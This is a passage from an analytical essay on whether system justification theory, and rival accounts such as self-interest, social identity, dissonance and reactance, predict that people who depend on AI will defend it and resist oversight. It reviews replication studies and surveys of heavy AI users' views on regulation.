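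Experiments of this size would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one on laziness in 2005. If the true effect were 0.3, each would have missed it about four times in ten, so a modest effect could still exist. Kakimoto and Kitamura call their work a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea in a different way, and some of the differences may matter. They asked about the poor rather than the obese, and they suggest that Japanese opinions of the poor may be too settled for one article to shift. They also suggest that people who have lived through years of economic stagnation may already feel that their system is under threat, so a critical article adds little. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Articles in Support of the Null Hypothesis*, which favours null results much as other journals favour positive ones.

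Kakimoto and three colleagues reported further failures in a different journal, *Japanese Psychological Research*, from another pair of preregistered experiments. FORRT's *A Replication of System-Threat Paradigm in Japan* dates the publication to 2026. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and so can provide evidence that there is none. According to FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, the effects that Kay, Jost and Young had found did not appear in either experiment. Kakimoto and Kitamura also describe an earlier Japanese study, by Murayama and colleagues, that is closer to the case of the hospital's AI system. In that study, threatening the health-care system did not make people justify it more or change how they saw society in general.

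Other researchers have also had trouble replicating this work. Two more papers on Jost's list appear in an online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research. The first reported that Canadian men took more romantic interest in women who fitted a traditional ideal after reading that Canada was in decline. FORRT's entry, *Loving Those Who Justify Inequality*, lists two failed replications, one from a large project in 2015 and one from 2023. The second paper was about product choices. In a replication with 497 participants, Baskin and colleagues tested whether threat would change who chose a T-shirt with a national design over an international one. FORRT's entry, *When Your World Must Be Defended*, gives a p-value of .82 for the pattern they were looking for, which is far from statistically significant.

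Related experiments have also failed to replicate. Jarret Crawford and colleagues could not reproduce a finding that news of racial progress makes Americans who think status differences are deserved see more bias against White people. PsyPost's *Study on racial progress and perceptions of anti-White bias fails to replicate* (2018) adds that people who thought America was just still tended to think that bias against White people was growing. Other psychologists had claimed that merely seeing money makes people defend the social system. FORRT's *Mere exposure to money increases endorsement of free-market systems and social inequality* lists two failed replications, and in one of them the average effect across four such experiments was 0.03.

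In their 2018 review, Friesen and colleagues emphasise that system justification depends on context, which could explain failed replications. An article about decline might have alarmed Canadians in 2005 but bored Japanese readers twenty years later. Kakimoto and Kitamura propose testing this by repeating the threat experiments in the United States today. But context doesn't explain the low power that Sotola and Credé found. They estimated what would happen if the original researchers repeated their own studies with new people from the same population, so the country and decade would be unchanged.

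If threat has little or no effect, a newspaper exposé of the hospital's AI system is less likely to make staff defend it, and they might believe the newspaper instead. That would be good for oversight. But almost none of these experiments varied dependence, so we can't infer much from them about people who depend on the system.

### Inequality

Jost and others have also predicted that people justify a system more when it is more unequal, because there is more unfairness to explain away. The political scientists Trump and White (2018) tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,020 Americans. Everyone saw one of two graphs of American income inequality from 1968 to 2010, both drawn from the same accurate figures. One had a vertical axis from 0 to 100, so the line looked almost flat. The other had a shortened axis, so the line climbed steeply. Kay, Gaucher and colleagues had also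 used shortened axes in their 2009 experiments, which did find that people defended the system.

The graphs changed what people believed. Of those who saw the steep line, 66 percent agreed that inequality had increased dramatically, compared with 40 percent of the others. But seeing the steep line did not make them defend the system. Each participant answered one of three sets of questions, which Trump and White converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Trust in institutions was 0.01 lower among those who saw the steep line, and belief in the fairness of the economy was 0.02 lower, but neither difference was significant. On the general questionnaire about whether American society is fair, the steep line lowered scores by 0.03, a small but significant drop (*p* = .03). Two smaller studies also found no increase in defense of the system.

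This is among the best of the later tests. Outside reviewers approved the design before the data came in, and the study was large enough to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations. The prediction also implied that poorer participants would react more strongly, but Trump and White found no consistent sign of this. They say people may still justify inequality for other reasons. Seeing a graph is also mild compared with losing a job, and they leave open whether inequality that people experience in their own lives would have a different effect.

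People accepted unwelcome information about their own country and, on one measure, thought slightly less of the country, which is encouraging for AI oversight. A radiologist who sees a graph of an AI system's rising error rates might likewise accept it and think less of the system. However, the participants had no choice about seeing the graph, and Shepherd and Kay claim that dependent people avoid such information in the first place.

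### Low status

In 2003, Jost, Pelham and colleagues reported signs in American surveys that the people who get the least from a system defend it the most. Low-income European Americans, African Americans and Latinos, for instance, were more likely than others to trust the government and to support limits on criticising it. If the same pattern holds for AI, workers who fare badly under an AI system might be its firmest supporters.

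Mark Brandt tested the prediction in 2013 with surveys from many years in the United States and from countries around the world. The average relationship was usually close to zero or the reverse of the prediction, according to FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*. Brandt concluded that the effect "is not a robust phenomenon".

Jost replies, fairly, that Brandt stretched the hypothesis by applying it to gender and education, which the original research did not cover. He adds that Brandt found no consistent evidence that groups follow their own interests either, so the results count against the rival theories just as much. Jost still thinks working-class support for the system needs explaining, but the explanation may simply be that income has little to do with how people judge institutions.

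A larger collaboration then looked for conditions under which the prediction might hold. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, used data from 12,788 people in 66 samples from 30 countries. The team included Jojanneke van der Toorn, who led the research on powerlessness, and some of the theory's best-known critics. Overall, people who placed themselves higher in society saw it as more legitimate. The researchers then tested eight factors that might reverse this pattern, such as a country's inequality and civil liberties, or whether people believed they contributed to inequality. Some weakened the link between status and legitimacy, but none reversed it.

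*Across borders and time* (Valdes, 2025), a doctoral thesis from New Zealand, reports mostly similar results. In China and the United States, people who felt they had higher status justified the system more. Objective measures of status gave the theory only weak and inconsistent support, and only in China. Data from 42 countries again largely supported the view that people support systems that serve them or their group.

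The thesis also tested whether justifying the system makes people feel better, which Jost and colleagues call its "palliative function". Valdes followed New Zealanders over four surveys. A standard analysis suggested that people who justified the system became more satisfied with life and, as a result, came to feel that they had higher status, but the effect disappeared under a more robust statistical technique. This makes it harder to use comfort to explain why a worried radiologist would dismiss a report of missed tumours.

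Valdes's last study gives the theory more support. It followed New Zealanders through the 2023 general election and found that the winners generally justified the system more than the losers, as self-interest would predict. But some disadvantaged people on the losing side kept defending the system. Feeling that the system was under threat, which fits system justification theory, explained this better than hope about the future, which fits a rival theory based on people's loyalty to their groups. The study measured what people felt and wasn't an experiment, so it doesn't cancel the failures in the previous experiments. But it suggests that threat may matter to some people for longer than it takes to read an article, since it followed them through a real political loss.

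The critics who developed that rival theory accept that disadvantaged people sometimes defend the system. In *Social identity explanations of system justification*, Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023) also accept the "wealth of evidence" about what strengthens or weakens this tendency. They dispute only whether explaining it requires a separate motive. They concede a lot, given the z-curve analysis a year earlier, and agreement between theorists doesn't make an experiment more likely to replicate.

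The surveys mean that low status alone is a poor guide to who will defend an AI system. A hospital porter whose shifts an algorithm sets would probably think less of it than the manager who bought it. But status and dependence differ. A consultant may depend heavily on an AI system that also makes her department rich, and a porter with another job offer may hardly depend on the scheduling algorithm.

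### Dependence

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the experiments that made people feel dependent on a country, a university or another authority, or of Shepherd and Kay's experiments with jargon. A replication could exist but be hard to find, as FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* describes even its own atlas of more than 4,400 findings as incomplete. But these experiments are central to the worry about AI, and most of the support for them so far comes from the researchers who proposed the idea.

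The closest later test was about the environment. In 2010, Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith reported that people who prefer the status quo respond better to environmental protection when they hear that it will preserve their way of life. Jost cites this as evidence that the motive to defend a system can lead people to support changes that seem to protect it, as well as to block change. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (Kim, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 567 people.

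In the original design, both groups read a message that made them feel dependent on their country, and only one group also read that protecting the environment would preserve their way of life. Kim and colleagues kept these two groups and added a third that read nothing. When they compared the original two groups, they found no evidence that the preservation message changed how system justification related to people's environmental intentions. The message did change how system justification related to their likelihood of signing petitions, so the replication partly succeeded.

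Only the third group had not read about dependence, and in that group, people who justified the system more had weaker intentions to protect the environment. Kim and colleagues suggest that both of the original messages may have weakened this link, and that a reminder of dependence could dampen the enthusiasm of people who oppose the status quo. If this happened with AI, a hospital that kept telling its staff how much they relied on its AI system might discourage the people who would otherwise push for changes.

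That is only a suggestion about legitimacy, because the experiment measured what people would do for the environment, not whether they trusted their country or avoided criticizing it. The third group, unlike the others, read no message, so dependence might not be the reason for any difference. A better-controlled test would give two groups messages of equal length, only one of them about dependence, and then ask what they thought of the government.

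Other evidence on dependence conflicts. Mazepus and van Leeuwen's European experiment contradicted the prediction, but Jost cites research by Zhang and Zhong that supports it. In China, poorer and less educated adults tend to have more children, and to have them earlier, so they depend more on government support. Zhang and Zhong argue that this dependence makes them more likely to defend the government's authority. Their dependence is real and lasts for years, which an experiment can't reproduce. But these families may approve of the government because it helps them, and poorer people in China may read different things and talk to different people than richer ones do.

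Friesen and colleagues could reasonably reply that context matters here too, since people may well resent a government that they rely on but regard as hostile. This would explain the conflicting results, but it would also make the prediction for AI less certain. Before applying it to a hospital, we would need to know whether the staff see the vendor as a benefactor or as a company that exploits their dependence.

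### Inescapability

No direct replication of the emigration experiments appears to exist either. The researchers did find the same basic result in their own later studies, using a different system and different measures, which gives it some support. That support is weaker in a field where the typical study was weak, because researchers who report three significant results may have run more than three experiments.

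Jost mentions one piece of evidence from outside the laboratory. Laurin (2018) found that both Democrats and Republicans judged Donald Trump's election more favourably one week after his inauguration than one week before it. He had taken office by then, so they may have been adjusting to something they could no longer prevent. But other things also happened in those two weeks, and some people may have been relieved that his first days in office were less dramatic than they had feared.

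The 30-country study by Brandt and colleagues provides weaker evidence. One of its eight predictions was that people of low status would justify the system more than people of high status when the social hierarchy seemed stable. This is close to Laurin's idea that people excuse an unfairness they are stuck with, because a hierarchy that won't change is hard to escape. The study did not find this pattern, so it doesn't support the idea that being stuck makes disadvantaged people the most loyal. Stability might still make rich and poor alike see the system as more legitimate.

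A proper replication of the first emigration experiment would not be expensive, since participants only read two short texts and answer some questions. With about 350 Canadian women instead of 28, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect less than a third as large as the one Laurin found. They could run an AI version at the same time by telling half of a hospital's staff that the contract for its diagnostic system ends next spring and the other half that it runs for ten more years.

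## What do the theory and its rivals predict for AI?

System justification theory predicts that people defend what they can't leave, so its prediction for AI depends on whether "the system" means one supplier or AI in general. Suppose a ten-year contract ties a hospital's staff to one AI supplier. When the contract ends, the hospital might change supplier within weeks, but it still can't read its scans without AI, because it no longer employs enough radiologists.

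### A model, a supplier or a way of working

An AI model on its own is not a system in the theory's sense. The supplier is a better candidate because it is an organisation with managers and rules. A way of working built around AI is also a better candidate, including the deadlines, staffing levels and training that only make sense if AI does part of the job.

Leaving one AI company is much easier than giving up AI altogether. A programmer can often switch to another company's model in an afternoon, losing little more than some habits and saved conversations. Without AI, the same programmer might work too slowly for clients to accept. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) quotes a young programmer who described "a pressure in the world to move faster" and thought that spending hours on a problem unaided was no longer worthwhile. The title of *If You're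 Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users of language models, is a remark by one of its participants. Neither person was complaining about a particular company.

The theory therefore predicts that most people will defend AI in general more than any one product. Someone who reads that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice might believe it, switch to a competitor and think no worse of AI. Blaming one company could even help them keep trusting the rest, much as people can blame a corrupt minister and still trust the government. Such a person might want the company fined but oppose new rules for the whole industry.

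Switching to another AI system is not always easy. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) is about users who campaigned to keep a single model and clearly found it hard to switch. Employees seldom choose their software, so a nurse may be unable to stop using a supplier's AI system without leaving her job.

The two explanations of why people defend what they depend on also differ on which system people will defend. If people are avoiding the discomfort of criticising something they need, they should defend the way of working that relies on AI, because they can't do without it. But if they are making up for a lack of personal control, they need something that appears to be in charge. Nobody is in charge of AI in general, so compensatory control theory applies better to a supplier or a government.

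### Measuring dependence on AI

Testing these predictions requires a way to tell who depends on AI. Milton and colleagues questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 of them agreed at least somewhat that they were dependent. These 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long their sessions lasted, although some American states require "companion" chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use.

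The researchers also gave everyone questions from existing scales of AI dependence, many of which borrow from addiction research. Most of the people who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent. For example, both groups typically expressed the strongest possible disagreement when asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access to chatbots. This isn't very surprising, since people can need something for their work without craving it, as an accountant depends on spreadsheets but probably doesn't get upset when she is away from them.

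When participants described dependence in their own words, they mentioned three things: using chatbots constantly, using them to save time, and delegating their learning, decisions or emotional life to them. Delegation is closest to what system justification theory means by dependence. A student who has a chatbot format her references to save time could still format them herself, but one who "completely depended on AI" to pass a maths class may not be able to do the maths. Delegation also makes chatbots harder to give up as people's skills fade. One participant wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot".

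The dependent participants thought better of AI. Asked to rate on a five-point scale whether society would benefit from a future full of chatbots, they typically answered 4, compared with 3 for the others. System justification theory predicts this difference, but it could also arise because people who like a tool use it more. Many dependent participants also saw the harm in their dependence, and one admitted that having AI do schoolwork had "decreased the amount of learning I've done". They mostly criticised their own habits, which they could do without thinking less of AI, but that may be because the researchers had asked them about themselves.

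For a measure better suited to the theory, researchers could ask people which of their tasks they could still do without AI, how much longer those tasks would take and what they would lose by going back. They could ask separately about switching to another supplier. Counting hours or messages would not distinguish someone who chats for fun from someone who can no longer do her job without AI.

### Self-interest and experience

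The simplest rival explanation is that people support AI because it benefits them. Regular users have learned what it does well and would lose something if a regulator restricted it, so they have a reason to support it even without a special motive to defend the system.

The best evidence for this comes from politics. *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification* (Valdes, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 24,009 people in 42 countries. People with higher socioeconomic status justified the system more, as did people at both ends of the political spectrum when the party they favoured was in power. A country's institutions mostly stay the same after an election, so people at both ends were probably responding to who was in power. By the same logic, radiologists would defend an AI system while it shortened their hours, and stop when the hospital used it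 to cut their jobs.

In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. This seems to leave little for system justification to explain about why people accept one use and reject another. The figure doesn't measure differences between people, so system justification could still help explain why a dependent user approves of a given use more than her neighbour does.

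Dependence may also partly shape how much benefit people perceive. In the experiments by van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost, dependent people judged the same outcomes more favourably than others did. If that happens with AI, a user could sincerely say that she supports a system for its benefits while overrating them because she needs it. Her response to bad news would be better evidence of why she supports it than her opinion of the benefits, since a patient acting out of self-interest, for example, has strong reason to find out whether the system misses tumours like hers.

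### Loyalty to a group

Social identity theorists think people support a system because of the groups they belong to. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin, Russell Spears and others have developed this idea into the social identity model of system attitudes. They attribute disadvantaged people's support for a system to two needs, seeing their group's position accurately and thinking well of the group. Rubin and colleagues give the example of people who call a hierarchy fair so that their low-ranking group won't look bitter. Hospital nurses might likewise praise an AI system that doctors control, to avoid seeming afraid of technology.

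Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification*, combined 359 results from 84 papers, covering 395,855 people. Overall, people who identified more strongly with a group justified the system slightly more, with a correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. But the correlation depended on the type of group. It was 0.33 for people's identification with their nation and −0.31 for groups built around opposition to the status quo, such as feminists.

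These results fit the social identity model, but both theories now predict them. Their predictions differ for people who identify with a low-status group that isn't political. System justification theorists expect such people to justify the system less, because loyalty to the group conflicts with loyalty to the system. Social identity theorists expect them to justify it more, provided that the hierarchy seems stable and legitimate. The average correlation between identifying with the group and justifying the system was about zero, which favours neither theory.

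Caricati and colleagues then sorted the studies by how stable or deserved each hierarchy seemed, and found a positive relationship where their model predicts one. But they turned to this explanation after finding no overall relationship, and they include the model's main proponents, so other researchers should test it on new data. None of the studies experimentally changed how strongly people identified with a group. The systems studied ranged from governments and economies to health care and relations between the sexes, but included no technology.

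The social identity model predicts that people will defend AI that belongs to a group they care about, even if they don't depend on it. A retired engineer might defend her old company's model even though she never uses it. A radiologist who depends on AI every day might attack it because her profession sees it as a threat. System justification theory would predict the reverse in both cases, so people whose loyalties and needs conflict would make a good test of the two theories.

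### Justifying one's own choices

Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that people will defend an AI system they chose, because admitting its faults would mean admitting a bad decision. Researchers often test the theory by asking people to write an essay against their own views. They tell some participants they can refuse and give others little choice. Those who feel free to refuse should shift their views more toward the essay's position, since they can't tell themselves they were forced to write it.

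In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people. The freedom to refuse made no significant difference to people's attitudes. But those who wrote against their own views, whether or not they had much choice, ended up less opposed to the position they had argued for than those who wrote a neutral essay.

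Critics objected that the participants with little choice still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Some of the researchers replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that several earlier studies had the same problem and still reported results supporting the theory. Most of the earlier experiments they listed had about 20 or fewer people per group, and the one they repeated originally had 10. They don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory, because they tested only one of the methods for studying it.

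The result makes it harder to test system justification in a hospital. If nurses defended an AI system they hadn't chosen, that seemed to rule out dissonance as an explanation. But if people can come to believe something just by arguing for it, nurses who reassure patients about the system every day might start to believe what they say. A better test would compare them with staff who use the system just as much but never have to explain it to anyone.

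### Resisting what one can't refuse

Reactance theory predicts nearly the opposite. When someone takes away a freedom, people value it more and try to get it back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* places the campaign it studied in a tradition of user protest that includes #DeleteFacebook and Reddit's "blackouts".

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, examined when people resist a restriction and when they rationalise it. In their first study, 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some then read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it probably would, if most officials voted for it. Compared with students who read about no such plan, those who read that the change was definite liked the idea of lower limits more, and those who read that it was probable liked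 it less. Both effects came from students who drove often. This makes sense if the reactions are motivated, since lower limits wouldn't restrict someone who never drives.

The second study tested 258 Americans' reactions to a ban on using a phone while driving. People who read that the ban was certain cared less about using their phones, and people who read that it might not pass cared more, even if the chance of failure was small. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India, which counts against the idea that people simply took the ban's certainty as a sign that it was sensible.

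The first study had about 25 people per group and p-values from .02 to .06, which is typical of weak studies that often fail to replicate. The second was stronger, with p-values of .005 or less for comparisons between the American and Indian bans. Laurin explained to the Association for Psychological Science that if nothing can be done about a restriction, "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall".

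If this is right, the timing of a decision about AI matters a great deal. Hospital staff might fight a system during a trial, then come to approve of it once it becomes permanent. Repeatedly telling the public that AI is inevitable might also weaken resistance to it, whether or not the claim is true. But Laurin and colleagues add that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, even if they are certain to take effect.

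Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people favoured restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they noticed it but had little mental capacity to spare. Resisting a policy may therefore take some effort, and staff on a busy hospital ward might accept a new AI system that they would have opposed in a quiet week.

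One experiment on compulsory AI found no sign of rationalisation. In *Designing AI to foster acceptance*, Alshakhsi, Almourad and colleagues (2025) asked 316 British people and 323 people from Arab Gulf countries to imagine contacting their internet provider through an AI agent. Some scenarios let them choose a human instead, while others required them to start with the AI. In scenarios where they knew nobody who had used the agent, British participants rated its benefits at 3.12 without a choice and 4.58 with one, on a scale from 0.6 to 8.4. They also saw more risk when they had no choice (5.08 against 4.14, on a scale from 0.5 to 8). The differences among Gulf participants were smaller but in the same direction.

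This result fits reactance, but it isn't a fair test of system justification. The compulsory agent "might transfer you to a human later", so the restriction was uncertain, and Laurin and colleagues would expect people to resist an uncertain restriction. Each participant also saw scenarios with and without a choice, which made the restriction hard to miss. Being unable to reach a person is also worse service, so self-interest could explain the result too.

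### Putting up with it

*The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (2026), a study of technology in American prisons, shows that resignation can easily pass for approval. One participant described being "completely defeated" after finding that nobody was accountable for a problem. The same person said you have to consider yourself lucky if a phone call works for the full 20 minutes, but compared this to being grateful that an attacker didn't also kick you. Another participant called such gratitude "technology Stockholm syndrome", after hostages who become attached to their captors.

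These prisoners had no alternative supplier and little hope of changing anything, so system justification theory would predict that they saw the technology as legitimate. Some did feel grateful, but at least one knew that the gratitude was misplaced. Researchers who asked only whether prisoners appreciated the technology would not have learned this.

Users of language models show milder signs of resignation. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, people explained their use by pointing to competitors and to institutional demands they couldn't change. One participant who had overstepped their usual limits described this as an exception forced by circumstances, rather than deciding it was fine after all. Such excuses also relieve dissonance, since people who feel they had to use AI don't need to believe it is good.

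### Studies of people who work under AI

Only one published study appears to have applied system justification theory directly to people living under an AI system. Li, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Understanding employee behavioral adaptation to AI-based job monitoring through system justification theory*, interviewed 25 employees of a company that uses AI, then surveyed 351 people three times. They conclude that the whole organisation defends AI monitoring despite its possible harms, and that employees under it withhold less effort. Employees who felt entitled to special treatment justified the monitoring less, and it raised their effort less.

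The study is limited because people may work harder under surveillance without approving of it. Li and colleagues' analysis suggests that monitoring increased effort partly by making employees anxious about their privacy. An anxious employee who stops slacking could be justifying the system, but she could equally be resigned to it or afraid of losing her job. The interviews are better evidence of justification, although employees may be guarded when talking about their employer.

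Other people dislike the idea of such monitoring. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to evaluate imaginary jobs that differed only in who monitored health and safety. They expected work to be less satisfying and meaningful under AI than under a human supervisor, even when a human worked alongside the AI. People may object to AI monitoring beforehand and come to justify it once they live with it, as the theory predicts. But the employees who hated it most may have left, so a survey of those who remained would find more support even if nobody had changed their mind.

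### Predictions that could tell the accounts apart

Most of these theorists did not have AI in mind, so the table extends their accounts to people who use AI or work under it. More than one account may be true of the same person. A nurse might resent a new system in March, give up objecting by June and sincerely approve of it a year later.

| Account | Views on regulation | News of a fault | Forced use | Exit becomes easy |
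|---|---|---|---|---|
| System justification | Oppose rules that imply AI is at fault; accept rules that promise to preserve it | Doubt or avoid the news, especially if stuck | Approve once the decision is final | Become more critical, even if they stay |
| Self-interest and experience | Support rules that protect them; oppose rules that make AI worse or dearer | Want to know, if the fault could hurt them | Judge the system by how well it works | Leave if there is something better, without changing their opinion |
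| Social identity | Follow their group | Doubt the news if it comes from a rival group | Accept it from their own group; resist it from outsiders | Stay or leave with the group |
| Cognitive dissonance | Oppose rules that imply they chose badly | Play it down if they chose the system | Change their opinion little, unless they must argue for the system | Defend it more if they stay, because staying is now a choice |
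| Reactance | Oppose limits on AI they want; support a right to refuse AI | Seize on it if someone forced AI on them | Resent it, especially while the decision might be reversed | Resent it less |
| Resignation | Support stricter rules but expect little from them | Believe it and carry on | Comply and still disapprove | Leave, and say openly what they already thought |

People's views on regulation are the least helpful evidence for telling the accounts apart. A heavy user who opposes a new AI law might be justifying the system, protecting a tool that saves her ten hours a week, or agreeing with her political party. Her reaction to news of a fault is more useful evidence, because self-interest predicts that she will want to know about the fault, while system justification predicts that she will avoid the news. But an executive who bought the system might also avoid the news, to protect her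 pride.

The theory and its rivals differ most in their predictions when people are forced to use an AI system or can easily stop using it. If a hospital requires staff to use one, system justification theory predicts that their private opinions of it will improve once the decision is final, even if the system works no better. The self-interest explanation predicts that opinions will improve only if the system performs better, and the resignation explanation predicts that they won't improve at all. To test these predictions, researchers would need to survey staff anonymously during the trial period and again after the decision.

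When it becomes easy to stop using a system, system justification theory predicts more criticism of it, whereas reactance and dissonance both predict less. Staff who had only resigned themselves to the system would also criticize it more in public, but their private opinion would stay as low as before. Researchers could therefore survey the same people anonymously shortly before a contract ends and again once they are free to switch. This would test loyalty to one supplier. To test loyalty to AI in general, a hospital would have to hire and train enough radiologists to work without it.

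## Do people who use AI more want less oversight of it?

Heavy users of AI are slightly less likely than other people to want more regulation of it, but most of them still want more. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, has the best figures. It reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. It counts people as heavy users if they had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, and as light users if they had used it less often. The table shows how each group judged the government's efforts to regulate AI, and how many people expected AI to be bad for the United States over the next ten years.

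| Group | People | Government has done too little | About the right amount | Too much | Expect AI's impact to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users, spring | 195 | 67% | 18% | 14% | 46% |
| Light users, spring | 585 | 70% | 21% | 8% | 47% |
| Heavy users, spring | 546 | 60% | 34% | 5% | 34% |
| Non-users, summer | 253 | 71% | 15% | 13% | 54% |
| Light users, summer | 583 | 70% | 21% | 8% | 40% |
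| Heavy users, summer | 483 | 63% | 29% | 6% | 29% |

Annenberg gives no margin of error for the gaps between these groups, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Weighting the answers to match the population makes the results less precise, so the 1,320 summer interviews give about the same precision as 790 from a simple random sample. The ratio between the two numbers, 1.67, is called the design effect.

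If the same ratio holds within each group, the summer gap of 8 points between heavy users and non-users has a margin of about 9 points either way, so it could easily be chance. Comparing heavy users with everyone else gives a gap of about 7 points with a margin of about 7, so it's unclear whether chance explains it. In spring, that comparison gave a gap of 9 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. But 1,241 people took part in both surveys, so the two results are not independent. Heavy users are probably a little less keen on new rules, but this is uncertain.

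The clearer difference is that heavy users are more satisfied with the current rules. In summer, 29 percent of them said the government had done about the right amount, compared with 15 percent of non-users, a gap well outside the margin of error. System justification theory would predict this, because someone who defends the status quo should like the present rules rather than ask for fewer. But someone who finds AI useful and has never been harmed by it might give the same answer.

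Non-users were the most likely to say that the government had done too much, even though they also had the lowest opinion of AI. Some may distrust regulators as well as AI companies. Others may have been guessing, since nearly half of non-users had heard little or nothing about AI.

Age might explain a small part of the difference between heavy users and the rest. People aged 30 to 49 use AI the most and are the least likely to want more regulation. Political party explains less, because Democrats and Republicans used AI about equally in the summer survey.

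### Seeing the benefits without denying the harms

Heavy users think much better of AI than non-users do. In summer, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 54 percent of non-users. This 25-point gap is three times the gap on regulation, so heavy users' better opinion of AI mostly does not lead them to oppose new rules.

Even AI enthusiasts are divided over regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that, in the spring survey, 43 percent of people who expected AI's impact to be "very positive" thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83 percent of those who expected it to be "very negative". People's opinion of AI therefore predicts their view of regulation much better than how often they use it does.

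Annenberg's questions about specific effects of AI are more useful for testing the theory. Heavy users were far more likely than non-users to expect benefits. In spring, 72 percent of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users. In summer, 44 percent of heavy users expected it to help education, compared with 14 percent of non-users. But the two groups were about equally likely to expect some harms. In summer, 69 percent of heavy users and 68 percent of non-users expected AI to be bad for privacy, and 57 and 58 percent, respectively, expected it to be bad for jobs.

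On privacy and jobs, heavy users mostly did not play down AI's faults. People protecting their faith in AI would be expected to do that as well as praise its strengths. The heavy users' answers look more like those of people who have learned what a tool is good for and still worry about it. Their worries may have softened somewhat, though. Only 39 percent of heavy users thought the effect on privacy would be "very negative", compared with 51 percent of non-users, and heavy users were also less pessimistic about children's safety.

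Daily users worry about AI almost as much as everyone else does. In a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI alone decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster medical treatment. Daily users made up 27 percent of respondents, so most of them must have wanted a human in charge of these decisions.

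### Who should do the overseeing

Heavy users of AI may differ from other people more over who should oversee it than over how much oversight it needs. The strongest evidence is the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). The network, a forum for government, industry and others, released the poll with the research company Morning Consult on the day of its annual gala. The gala's sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

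The poll's respondents said whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their own member of Congress. Among people who used AI several times a day, 44 percent chose the chief executive and 34 percent chose their member of Congress. In the public as a whole, 26 percent chose the chief executive, 34 percent chose their member of Congress and 40 percent weren't sure. The heaviest users were therefore as likely as the public to choose their member of Congress, but fewer of them were unsure and more chose the chief executive.

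These users may not have been typical. Two-thirds of them supported a local AI data centre, but only 17 percent of heavy users did in Annenberg's survey a few weeks later. Annenberg defined heavy use more loosely, so that it covered 34 percent of adults instead of 18 percent, but this can't explain the whole gap. If half of Annenberg's heavy users had been as supportive as Morning Consult's, at least a third of the whole group would have been in favour. The wording of the questions may explain some of the rest. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre. Morning Consult also asked about data centres that came with benefits such as cheaper electricity, which raised public support from 34 to 50 percent. It is unclear from the network's summary whether the two-thirds supported a data centre with or without these benefits.

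However, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, found a similar pattern in its own survey. Frequent users supported regulation but were more open than others to a role for technology companies. An industry-friendly forum and a campaign group are unlikely to share the same bias, so their agreement makes the finding more believable.

If it is right, heavy use could weaken oversight even though heavy users want AI regulated. A person who trusts AI companies to judge what the rules should be might be content with rules the companies write and enforce themselves. She would tell a pollster that she supports regulation, but nobody outside the companies would have the authority to stop a faulty system.

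### Feeling informed

Daily users also overestimate how well they understand AI. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, a test on which tossing a coin would score 50 percent on average. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, but their average score was 49 percent. In the whole sample, 59 percent said they understood the basics, and the average score was 48 percent.

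This makes it hard to argue that heavy users think better of AI because they understand it better. They may know a lot about what it does for them, which the 12 statements may not have covered. But a patient who uses a chatbot every day to manage her illness, and knows it usually gives sensible advice, could still be wrong about when it is likely to fail.

The result also fits poorly with Shepherd and Kay's account, in which people who find a subject confusing come to depend on an authority and so trust it more. Most daily users of AI don't say they find it confusing, so they seem to lack the feeling that is supposed to start this process. If they trust AI too much, overconfidence would be a simpler explanation.

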